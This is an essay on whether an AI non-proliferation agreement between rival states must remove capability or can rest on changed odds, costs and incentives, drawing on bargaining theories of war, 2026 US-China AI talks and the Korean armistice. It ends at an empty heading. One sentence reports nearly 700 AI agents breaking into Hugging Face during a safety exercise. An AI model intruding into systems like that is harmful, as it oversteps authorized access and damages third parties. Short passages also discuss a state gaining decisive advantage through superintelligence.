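# Must an AI non-proliferation agreement disarm a rival, or can it rest on changed odds and costs?

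## Two ways to stop a rival: taking the means or changing the incentive

States that fear a rival's advanced artificial intelligence can try to stop it through one of two kinds of agreement. Capability removal takes away or destroys the means of building the system, so the rival cannot proceed even if it wants to. An incentive-based settlement leaves some or all of the means in place and holds because each side expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. The question is whether changing the incentives is enough to make those states safe, or whether the rival must be disarmed.

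A government that insists on removing its rival's means of developing AI has to persuade the rival to give up laboratories and data centres that it probably sees as the source of its future wealth and military strength, and then make sure that nothing remains hidden. Changing the rival's incentives demands much less of the rival, but the rival could still change its mind.

Governments might want to prevent quite different harms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions autonomous AI systems that could at worst cause human extinction, military AI that upsets mutual deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and rising unemployment. A government that worries about military defeat cares mostly about what its strongest rival can do, while one that worries about pandemics cares about what everyone can do.

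### Clausewitz on why wars end

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz dealt with the same problem in war. In Book I, chapter 2 of *On War* (1832), he asks what a war has to achieve before it can end. He answers that in theory one side must disarm the other by destroying its army, occupying the country from which it could raise a new one, and breaking its will to go on. In real wars, however, he writes that disarming the enemy is "rarely attained in practice" and is "not a condition necessary" to peace (J. J. Graham's translation). States have signed many treaties while both armies could still fight.

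According to Clausewitz, a government that can still fight may make peace because it thinks victory is improbable or would require too much sacrifice. The value of the war's political object determines how much the government will sacrifice for it. Once the sacrifice exceeds that limit, the government gives up the object and makes peace.

Both grounds carry over fairly directly to an arms agreement. A rival without chips or data centres corresponds to the disarmed enemy. A rival that has them may still hold back because it expects to lose the race, or expects others to catch and stop it in time, which corresponds to Clausewitz's improbability of victory. It may also hold back because racing would lose it trade or invite an attack, which corresponds to his excessive price. An agreement can also reward restraint, for instance with a share in the benefits of AI that others develop.

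The analogy has a serious limit, because Clausewitz writes about ending a fight that is already under way. Armies at war lose men and money every day, so peace brings immediate relief. A state that keeps an AI agreement gives up a gain that it does not yet have and whose size nobody knows, and the temptation to break the agreement may grow as the technology gets closer. Weariness can end a war on a particular day, but an AI agreement has to keep looking better than racing for as long as it lasts.

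### The expected value of racing

Clausewitz's two grounds fit into a short formula. The expected value of racing is what a state expects from pursuing a capability: each outcome's value weighted by its probability, less the costs. In the simplest case, where success is worth something and failure is worth nothing, this is

p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success and c the cost of trying. Write S for what the state gets from keeping the settlement. The state keeps the settlement as long as S is larger than p × V − c.

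Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of winning (V) is 100, the chance of success (p) is 0.4 and the cost of racing (c) is 10. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so a state that reasons this way will race rather than accept a settlement worth 25. If inspections or export controls lower the chance of success to 0.3, racing is worth only 20, and the state will prefer the same settlement even though it still has all its engineers and most of its machines.

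With p back at 0.4, raising c from 10 to 20 also lowers the expected value of racing to 20, below the settlement of 25. A better offer can work too. If p and c stay at their first values, raising the settlement from 25 to 35 makes restraint worth more than the 30 expected from racing. Small changes to several of these values can add up, so the agreement need not depend on any one of them alone. Both states must do better under the agreement than by racing. Theorists of war call the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting the bargaining range.

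The best argument for complete removal under this formula is that it works regardless of V, the value of success. Removal sets p to zero, so racing is worth −10 even if V is a thousand. The incentive-based settlement that worked, with p at 0.3, c at 10 and the settlement at 25, fails once V rises above about 117. That is only a sixth more than assumed, and estimates of what advanced AI is worth differ by far more than that.

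A second difficulty is that the outcome depends on the rival's own estimates of p, V and c, which another government can only guess. The formula also treats the rival's conduct as fixed. A state that holds back while the other side secretly races may end up worse off than if both had raced, so S depends on how far the state trusts the agreement to bind the other side.

Finke's paper shows how small the cost term c could be in practice. Assuming that the signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, Finke argues that only minor material factors would bind the great powers, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is worth most where states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which Finke calls uncertain. An agreement that relies on c alone would therefore need something more concrete than reputation to deter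 violations.

### What AI capability consists of

Disarming a rival means removing some part of its AI capability. That capability has four main parts, and some are much easier to count or take away than others.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. It is the most tangible of the four, since inspectors can count chips, and large data centres occupy land and draw power. A government can also refuse to sell chips, seize them, or bomb the data centre. But companies rent computing power across borders, so a chip's user may be in a different country from its owner.

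Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, and anyone who copies the file has the system. A state can delete the file in front of inspectors, but that doesn't show whether other copies exist. Algorithms, the methods developers use to train systems and run them efficiently, exist in published papers, in private code and in the heads of the people who work on them. A government could list these skilled people and perhaps forbid them certain work, but it cannot take back what they know.

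Training data matters too, so Finke concludes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, even if it were set below what developers commonly use today. Better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems trained under the cap. A rival that loses its data centres can also rebuild them. Finke cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months, and the quickest construction of a frontier facility so far at about four months.

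In practice, removing a state's AI capability would mostly mean removing its compute. The state would keep its knowledge and people as latent capability, meaning what would let it build a capability it does not now have. A state that had lost its data centres would still have to prefer not to rebuild them, so even a removal agreement depends partly on incentives.

### Agreements with a rival and agreements against third parties

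The term "non-proliferation" can mislead here, because in the nuclear field it mostly means keeping weapons from states that do not have them. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, five states kept their arsenals and the others promised to build none. A similar AI agreement would keep the strongest systems from smaller states, criminals or terrorists. The leading powers share an interest in this, since neither loses ground to the other by denying a weapon to someone else. Something similar may lie behind Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi's remark in September 2026 that the Chinese and American leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

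The choice between disarming a rival and dissuading it arises mainly in agreements between the leading rivals, where each must give up an advantage over the other. Much of the nuclear evidence instead comes from cases in which strong states pressed weaker ones, so applying it to Washington and Beijing requires some care.

The two kinds of agreement are connected, because a pact between leaders that ignores everyone else would hold only as long as everyone else stays behind. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China sign a limit, some weaker states stay outside, and one of these outsiders then acquires enough chips to catch up. The signatories would want a way out, and Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which matches the time needed for that fastest construction.

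### The main positions

Most views on what an agreement should do fall along a line that runs from taking everything to taking nothing.

At one end of the range, supporters of full removal would close or dismantle the facilities that can produce the most dangerous systems, and some writers would permanently ban certain levels of capability. The argument for full removal is that it reduces the rival's chance of success, p, to zero, so the agreement would survive a change of government in the rival state or a sudden rise in what people think AI is worth. But it requires the largest sacrifice from the leading state and relies on inspections that would have to find nearly everything. It also cannot remove knowledge, as just described.

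The next option along is to limit further progress, typically with a ceiling on training compute that the parties could raise in steps. States would keep their industries and the systems they already use, so it is easier to imagine them signing. The obvious objection is Finke's point about data and algorithms. Another is that every signatory would stay close to the limit and keep its equipment. Some designs try to address this with hardware that lets one signatory halt another's AI development, so the rival keeps its machines but loses some of its freedom to use them.

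Deterrence alone is at the far end. States agree on no limits, and each threatens to sabotage a rival's project if it gets too close to dominance. The threat affects both p and c and requires no inspectors on the rival's territory. But the threatening state must be able to find the target in time and damage it badly enough to matter, and the rival must believe the attack would come.

Some people think no deal with a rival can be checked. Their view concerns what inspectors can find out, not how much an agreement should take, so it does not belong on this line. Someone who holds it may favour deterrence or racing. The argument for it is that people can copy and hide software. If neither side can confirm that the other is complying, S shrinks for both, because each has to allow for cheating. But large data centres are visible, and inspectors may not need to catch every violation if they catch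 the big ones early enough for the other side to respond.

American officials have mostly objected on different grounds. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. This is an objection to having a binding regime at all, so proving that inspectors could enforce one would not answer it.

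### The United States and China in 2026

Neither the United States nor China has announced any limit on building AI. They have a dialogue, a channel for emergencies, and some general promises.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The same week, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November.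 Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. A similar incident had already happened in the summer, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he did not want to open American work to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

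Expectations for November were modest but fairly concrete. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The results reported since then come from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Nobody has announced what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

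The most specific result is that, according to Bessent, both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides keep to the understanding, it restricts how they use AI but not what they can build.

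Meanwhile, Washington is acting alone to reduce China's chances. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. In the formula's terms, Washington is trying to lower p and raise c without offering any S in return. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump himself has pointed out the policy's weakness, which is that China also makes chips and will make more if it cannot buy American ones.

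Estimates of how far China is behind vary with what is measured. Finke uses Emberson's (2026) estimate of around seven months between the best American and Chinese models. Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, but this is hard to assess because he gave no measure for it. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. For models, the seven-month estimate deserves the most weight, though it is second-hand here and will soon be out of date.

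Finke notes that the incentives of states entering an agreement may depend sensitively on this gap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this puts its own p well above zero and will want a lot in exchange for stopping. If the true gap were eighteen months, and Beijing knew it, China would expect to give up less by stopping, while Washington would have a larger lead to protect and less reason to bargain it away.

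## Why rivals can settle without disarming, and when they cannot

The size of the gap between two rivals affects the terms each will demand, but it doesn't rule out a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is so wasteful. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. When they fight anyway, something must have kept them from finding or trusting that agreement.

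### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. (Here p is the chance of winning a war, whereas in the formula for racing it was the chance of building the capability.)

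A expects p − a from war, so it prefers any peaceful share x larger than p − a. B expects 1 − p − b from war and 1 − x from peace, so it prefers peace when x is smaller than p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Changing the odds of winning moves the range of deals that two rivals both prefer to fighting, while lowering the costs of fighting narrows it. Fearon gives the example of two players, A and B, who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. A's share of the total can therefore be anything between 0.3 and 0.7. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.5 and 0.9 but stays equally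 wide. If the odds stay even and the cost to each side falls from 0.2 of the total to 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55.

Fearon measures a and b relative to the value of the stake, so a more valuable stake narrows the range even if the war would be just as destructive. That could make settling harder if governments come to think that almost everything depends on AI.

This derivation does not require either side to disarm. Even a weak B gets something, because A would rather concede a little than fight. But B gets that share only because it can fight, so demanding that B disarm also means demanding that it accept worse terms in every later negotiation.

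### Hidden strength and bluffing

The two sides may fail to see the range if they disagree about the odds. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon considers this explanation incomplete, because rational governments that disagree should suspect that one of them knows something the other doesn't, and they could share what they know.

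Rivals often fail to settle because each gains from exaggerating its readiness to fight. If B could get A to demand less by claiming to be ready, B would do so whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that in his model, an announcement that B loses nothing by making changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, which can itself make war more likely.

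He illustrates both halves of the problem with historical examples. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already discounted such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could hardly correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere statement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI developer that had to prove its strength by opening its systems to a rival would face a similar problem.

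Whether rivals can settle depends partly on what they don't know about each other. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish uncertainty about how much a rival minds fighting from uncertainty about how strong it is. If only the first is hidden, a mediator can propose dividing the stake in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept. If strength is hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong state then has to run some risk of war to get a larger share, because weak states would copy its demands if making them were safe.

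AI seems to be the harder case. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that satellite images can give a fair idea of a rival's data centres, but not of the algorithms running in them or what the resulting systems can do. Delaney expects rivals' systems to become harder to assess as developers keep their best models internal for longer, though spies inside the leading project would help.

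But better information would not prevent every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. It fought after becoming fairly confident that he wanted more than it would ever give. In the usual models of hidden information, a fully informed Britain would always have offered him enough to avoid war. Inspectors in a rival's laboratories might likewise find that no acceptable concession would satisfy the rival.

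### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon's third possible cause of war is a stake that the sides cannot split. If only one of two princes can sit on a throne, the bargaining range may exist in theory but contain no achievable outcome.

Fearon himself doubts that indivisible stakes explain much. Most disputes involve several issues, so a state that loses on one can gain on another or accept payment. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. When governments reject such solutions, Fearon thinks the reason usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the thing being disputed. For example, nineteenth-century European states could in principle have alternated kings every few years, but their people would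 not have accepted it.

Powell argues that disputes over an indivisible object are really a problem of keeping promises. Suppose two states want such an object, have even chances of winning a war over it, and would destroy a fifth of its value by fighting. If the object is worth 1, war is worth 0.4 to each state and a coin toss is worth 0.5, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss then has to hand over the object, and may decide to fight for it after all.

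Only one state can be first to build the most advanced AI, but states could still divide the revenue from the systems, access to them and perhaps control of them. They would find it hard to divide the power that the first state might gain over everyone else, including the power to cancel whatever it had promised to share.

### Promises that a stronger rival would break

A commitment problem arises when two sides cannot make a deal they would both like because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. Fearon applies this to a state that expects its rival to grow stronger. The rival can promise to remain moderate, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the declining state will have to accept. The declining state may therefore launch a preventive attack. According to Fearon, it does so more from fear of the peace terms it would later have to accept than from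 fear of a later invasion.

In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though not that it caused the war alone.

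A two-period example shows how large a shift in power has to be to prevent a settlement. A is now the declining state. B's chance of winning a war is p in the first period and p + Δ in the second. The stake is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. A makes the offers. It values the future a little less than the present, so it multiplies anything it gets in the second period by δ, a number slightly below 1. War has a one-time cost of a for A and b for B.

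If A attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p and holds the stake in both periods, so it expects

(1 − p)(1 + δ) − a.

If A waits, the most it can get now is the whole stake, worth 1. In the second period B would expect p + Δ − b from a war, so A has to offer it that much and keeps 1 − p − Δ + b. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p − Δ + b).

Setting the first amount above the second and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves a short condition. A attacks if

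δΔ > p + a + δb.

The left side is what A loses through B's growth. On the right, p is the extra share B can give up today to placate A, a is the cost A saves by not fighting, and δb is what A can still extract later because B also wants to avoid a war. With p = 0.3, a = b = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.495, and the threshold for Δ is 0.52. A would attack only if it expected B's chance of winning to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.82.

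Attacking is worth 1.265 to A in this case. Waiting is worth 1.38 if B's chance will rise to 0.7, so A keeps the peace, but only 1.19 if it will rise to 0.9, so A attacks. In the peaceful case, B willingly gives A the whole stake today because B expects to do well in the second period.

B also has a reason to limit its own growth. If B heads for 0.9, A attacks, and B can expect 0.485 from the war. If B stops at 0.8, A waits, and B gets at least 0.665. Fearon argues more generally that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He sees this in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain too.

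### How large a shift is too large

The two-period example is only an illustration. Fearon and Powell both model the dispute as going on forever, and their thresholds are considerably lower. The table applies their conditions to similar numbers, with δ at 0.95 and B's chance of winning starting at 0.3.

| Version | How long the stake lasts | What war costs | Rise in B's chance that leads A to attack |
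|---|---|---|---|
| Two-period example | Two periods | 0.1 to each side, once | More than 0.52 |
| Powell | For ever | A fifth of the stake in every period | More than 0.28 |
| Fearon | For ever | 0.1 to each side, once | More than 0.016 |

The gap comes mostly from the size of the prize relative to the cost of war. With δ at 0.95, a stake that yields 1 in every period forever is worth 20 today. A one-time loss of 0.1 is tiny by comparison, so in Fearon's version A has almost nothing to lose by fighting. The rising state also makes the demands in Fearon's version, which leaves A a little worse off. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of everything that follows, so the losses from fighting stay large however long the prize lasts. As states become perfectly patient, Powell's threshold falls to 0.25.

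An agreement therefore has to keep the shift in power below a threshold, but it need not eliminate B's capability. Even under Fearon's condition, which permits almost no growth, B keeps the strength it already has. A needs a reliable limit on how much stronger B will become. How strict that limit must be depends on how long the advantage would last and how much the war would destroy. Using 0.52 as an estimate for real states would make the limit far too loose.

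Removal can cause a commitment problem of its own. If B dismantles its facilities, its chance of winning falls, and A can then demand more. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war both had wanted to avoid. A state asked to surrender its data centres has the same reason to refuse, unless its rival gives up something comparable at the same time.

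Powell reports a later result by Fearon that two states bargaining over a source of military power never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when a concession makes the odds jump, as giving up a mountain pass might, though how large the jump must be depends on the details. Where war destroys a fixed share of the stake and the satisfied state makes the demands, Powell finds that a fairly large jump is necessary. Two AI powers would be closer to the case in which states never fight if they reduced their computing capacity in matched steps than if one had to close its largest data centre first.

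The advantage of striking first can also shift power. Suppose each side wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if it is attacked first. The 0.3 difference exceeds the combined war costs of 0.2, so any division leaves at least one side tempted to strike. Powell treats this as a rapid shift in power because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and notes that European leaders had the same weapons before July 1914 and stayed at peace. He thinks it more often narrows the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes war more likely.

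### Growth that a rival cannot see

The examples so far assume that A knows how fast B is growing. In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), B grows by choosing to invest in arms, and A may or may not be able to observe that investment. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from such decisions, not from ordinary economic growth.

In the model, peace prevails if A can see B's investment perfectly. B knows that A would attack before a large build-up was finished, so B doesn't start one. If B can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present A with a finished weapon. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building anything. B can therefore be attacked even when it is innocent, because it cannot prove its innocence.

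This is a strong argument for inspections that leave the means in place. For the threat of a response to work, inspections would need to detect a build-up while A can still respond. A would need inspections even if the means were removed, because it would still have to know that B had no hidden facility.

The model fits AI less well in one respect. Other countries can recognise and condemn a government's decision to enrich uranium to weapons grade, but a company's data centre may serve ordinary customers and also add to its country's military power. Even if A sees every chip, it may not know which investments to threaten to punish, and threatening to punish all of them would amount to threatening B's economy.

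### When peace costs more than war

Fearon's basic model includes the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed, which Powell adds. Suppose two patient states spend m₁ and m₂ in every period to deter each other, and a war would destroy a share d of their resources. Even if neither can gain an advantage by arming for a surprise attack, at least one of them prefers war when m₁ + m₂ is larger than d. For example, if each spends 0.12 and war would destroy 0.2, peace costs 0.24, which is more than war. An attack advantage would make war attractive at even lower levels of spending.

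In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He feared that the country could not keep paying for deterrence, though, as Powell notes, he apparently thought it would work.

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) calls this "costly peace" and concludes that some wars leave both sides better off than the peace they replace. In his account, the costs of peace include arming, using sanctions or rewards to impose a policy, and extracting tribute. He explains the Iraq War by the costs of arming.

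When arms are expensive, states can bargain over how much to spend on them. If the two states in the example agreed to spend 0.08 each, peace would cost 0.16 and both would prefer it to war. An agreement can make peace more stable without disarming anyone, as long as inspection costs less than the arms it replaces. But a payment made to keep the peace can also be spent on weapons. Baliga and Sjöström describe a government that makes rebels more dangerous by buying them off, and cite a 2007 model by Jackson and Morelli in which the government may prefer to fight. They add that a series of short deals may avoid this war if power grows smoothly with wealth. If a state were paid to stop an AI programme, it would therefore matter whether it could spend the money on getting back into the race.

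Costly peace probably explains less about AI than about missiles, because a data centre can pay for itself by serving customers, whereas a missile earns nothing. Governments and companies may therefore sustain an AI race for a long time without feeling that they must end it. This reduces both the saving from an agreement and the pressure to attack.

### Advanced AI as a shift in power

Delaney applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and concludes that the commitment problem is the more serious of the two main causes of war. A state that developed ASI alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no other state could constrain it. It might gain this advantage by outgrowing other states economically, inventing new weapons, or finding a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Delaney thinks such an advantage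 is more than 50% likely if only one state develops ASI.

Such a state could break any earlier treaty without suffering for it. Its rivals know this and may prefer to attack while they still can. Delaney stresses that the rivals need not object to ASI itself. They would find a guarantee that its owner would share the wealth and leave other countries alone far more attractive than risking a nuclear war, but no such guarantee exists.

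Two readers replied to Delaney that the danger is much smaller. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10% and thought that almost none of the military capabilities people expect from ASI would reliably destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate. This reader also thought that outdoing the best human hackers would be very hard and that there might be defences against drone swarms. The other expected ASI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would develop slowly, more like computers than nuclear weapons.

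This disagreement affects which thresholds are crossed. Suppose B would win a war today with probability 0.3 and would be certain to win with a decisive advantage. If B has an even chance of getting that advantage, its expected chance of winning rises by half of 0.7, or 0.35. This is below the threshold in the two-period example but above Powell's 0.28. If B has a one in ten chance, the rise is 0.07, which exceeds only Fearon's threshold. Delaney's 50% applies only if one state develops ASI alone, so the figure for a race that has just begun should be lower. It would rise as the leading project got closer to ASI, so a deal that looked safe at the start could fail later.

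The destruction war causes, by contrast, makes settlement easier. For patient states, Powell's condition for war is that Δ(1 − d) exceeds d, where Δ is the shift in power and d is the share that war destroys. If war would destroy half of everything, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Two countries that can devastate each other with nuclear weapons should therefore be able to settle despite almost any shift in power. This is probably the best argument that the United States and China can settle without disarming each other.

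It has two weaknesses. First, a decisive advantage might include protection against nuclear retaliation, which would remove the threat that makes war too damaging today. Second, a preventive attack need not be a full war. If A could cripple B's AI programme at a loss of 2% of what is at stake, the same condition would put the threshold at about 0.02, and A would be tempted to stop even small shifts.

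That figure exaggerates the temptation, though, because Powell assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. An attack on data centres gains A only the time B needs to rebuild them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise the underlying objection that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it wipes out one side. After an attack, B still has its latent capability and has a better reason to use it, so A may face the same choice again a year or two later.

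### Sharing the gains or slowing the race

Even a very large Δ might leave room for a deal if B shared what it gained. A promise to share profits later doesn't help much, since B could stop paying once it was dominant. In the two-period example, B can compensate A only with what it hands over today, and today's stake may be small compared with permanent dominance. If B instead shares the capability itself, so that A receives the same systems at the same time, B's chance of winning a war hardly rises, and A no longer has to rely on B's generosity. But a state with a lead would be giving away what it was racing for, and two states with the system can leak it to third parties more easily than one.

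Delaney suggests some less drastic ways to make the promise credible. AI might improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. Developers might also build the system to refuse to help its own country overpower others. That safeguard would still depend on inspection, because B would have to convince A that it could not switch the safeguard off or train another system without it.

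The other option is to slow the shift. In Powell's version, with the numbers from the table, A attacks if B's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in a single period. If the same rise happens in equal steps over ten periods, A never has a reason to attack, because it collects large concessions along the way and discounts the losses that come at the end. Two periods, or even five, are still too few. If a period is a year, a slowdown of a few months would do very little for this particular problem.

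A slowdown also has to cover both sides. When Washington restricts chip sales to China, it slows the Chinese growth it fears but widens the American lead that Beijing fears, so in the model one government's Δ falls while the other's rises. A joint limit could keep both below the threshold, which gives the two governments a reason to bargain over the pace of AI even if neither would consider giving AI up.

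### Leaders who are neither united nor rational

The theory treats a state as one person who calculates well, which Fearon acknowledges is a simplification. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, and leaders may misjudge the odds for reasons unrelated to secrets. Fearon would expect a rational government to become less confident of victory when its opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis.

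Powell models one kind of disunity. A faction in power may be more likely to keep office after winning a war than after signing a compromise. The faction may then choose to fight even though the country as a whole would gain from the deal, because it would rather have a large share of a smaller total. Removing the foreign rival's advantage would not solve this problem. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the president or party that signed it expected to lose office for "giving up the lead", or if companies that profit from racing could bring down the government.

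Pride and ideology can remove the bargaining range. Baliga and Sjöström cite Blattman for this argument but leave such cases out of their survey, because a war between sides that accept no middle ground is not a bargaining failure. An American government that saw any joint control of AI as surrender would leave no bargaining range, whatever the odds and costs.

Misjudgement can also keep the peace for a while. One of Delaney's critics expects governments to be sceptical of a decisive advantage, and a government that doesn't believe in the shift won't attack to prevent it. A's decision depends on the Δ that A expects, not the true one. But a demonstration or an intelligence report could suddenly change that expectation, after years in which nobody thought an agreement was necessary.

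Even if leaders are rational, the theory identifies situations in which war can happen but does not predict when it will. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this criticism of Fearon's conditions, calling them necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. This is a reason for an AI agreement to leave both sides much better off than fighting would. Terms that leave them barely better off would satisfy the formula, but a small error in either government's estimates could make the agreement collapse.

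## Wars and arms treaties that ended with both sides still armed

Most wars between states have ended without either side losing the means to fight. Min (2025) finds in *Words of War* that negotiated agreements ended two-thirds of the conflicts between states over the past two centuries. According to a review by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, Reiter (2010) counts about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 in *How Wars End* as "absolute", meaning that the victor annexed the loser or imposed a new regime on it.

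Mounting losses and fading hopes of victory normally push a government towards peace. But Reiter argues that a government that expects its enemy to break the peace later may fight on despite both, until the enemy is no longer able to break it. This is the commitment problem, arising in the middle of a war. If Reiter is right, a settlement between armed enemies needs something other than trust to sustain it. The Korean armistice of 1953, the naval treaty of 1922 and the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 each had something of the kind, and they lasted for very different lengths of time.

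### Korea: from conquest back to a ceasefire line

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and its leader Kim Il-sung expected to win within a month. The United Nations Command, the American-led force defending the South, at first aimed only to restore the border at the thirty-eighth parallel. In September it landed troops at Incheon, and within two weeks the North Koreans had fled back across the border. The Command then decided to eliminate the North Korean state, believing that China would stay out.

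In late November more than 300,000 Chinese troops attacked and drove the Command back down the peninsula. By June 1951 the front had settled close to where the war had begun. The United States had suffered about 73,600 casualties, South Korea about 180,000, and China and North Korea more than a million. In his chapter *The "Talking War" in Korea*, Min writes that leaders on both sides had by then privately given up on outright victory.

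Washington thus took up the aim of removing the North Korean regime when it looked easy and dropped it when China made it hard. Reiter complicates this a little by dating President Truman's decision to conquer the North to before the war had turned in America's favor. If he is right, the prospect of an easy victory can't explain the decision, though fear of a second North Korean attack could.

Korean War armistice talks began on 10 July 1951. Both sides agreed to keep fighting during them, since neither trusted the other to stop. More than 700 meetings followed. The Communist side wanted the ceasefire line at the thirty-eighth parallel, while the United Nations Command wanted it at the actual front, which ran mostly north of the parallel. They settled on the front in November, and the Command offered to keep that line if the two sides could agree on everything else within thirty days. Communist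 forces used the thirty days to dig in and resupply.

By May 1952 the return of prisoners was the only issue left to settle, according to the US Army history on Korean War Online. China and North Korea wanted all their prisoners back, as the 1949 Geneva Convention provided. The UN Command wanted each prisoner to choose, because many were Chinese Nationalists or South Koreans whom the Communist armies had forced to serve. Secretary of State Dean Acheson admitted that the dispute had been "wholly unexpected". Truman later wrote, in a passage that the U.S. Department of War quotes, that he had insisted "we could not give ground".

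The Command broke off the talks in October 1952. They resumed the next April, after Eisenhower became president and Stalin died, and the Communist side accepted the Command's final offer on 4 June. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed any deal that left Korea divided and tried to wreck this one by releasing about 25,000 prisoners. The armistice went ahead on 27 July 1953, with a neutral commission to make sure the remaining prisoners could choose whether to go home. China suffered half of its casualties after the talks began.

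### What the Korean talks reveal about information and commitment

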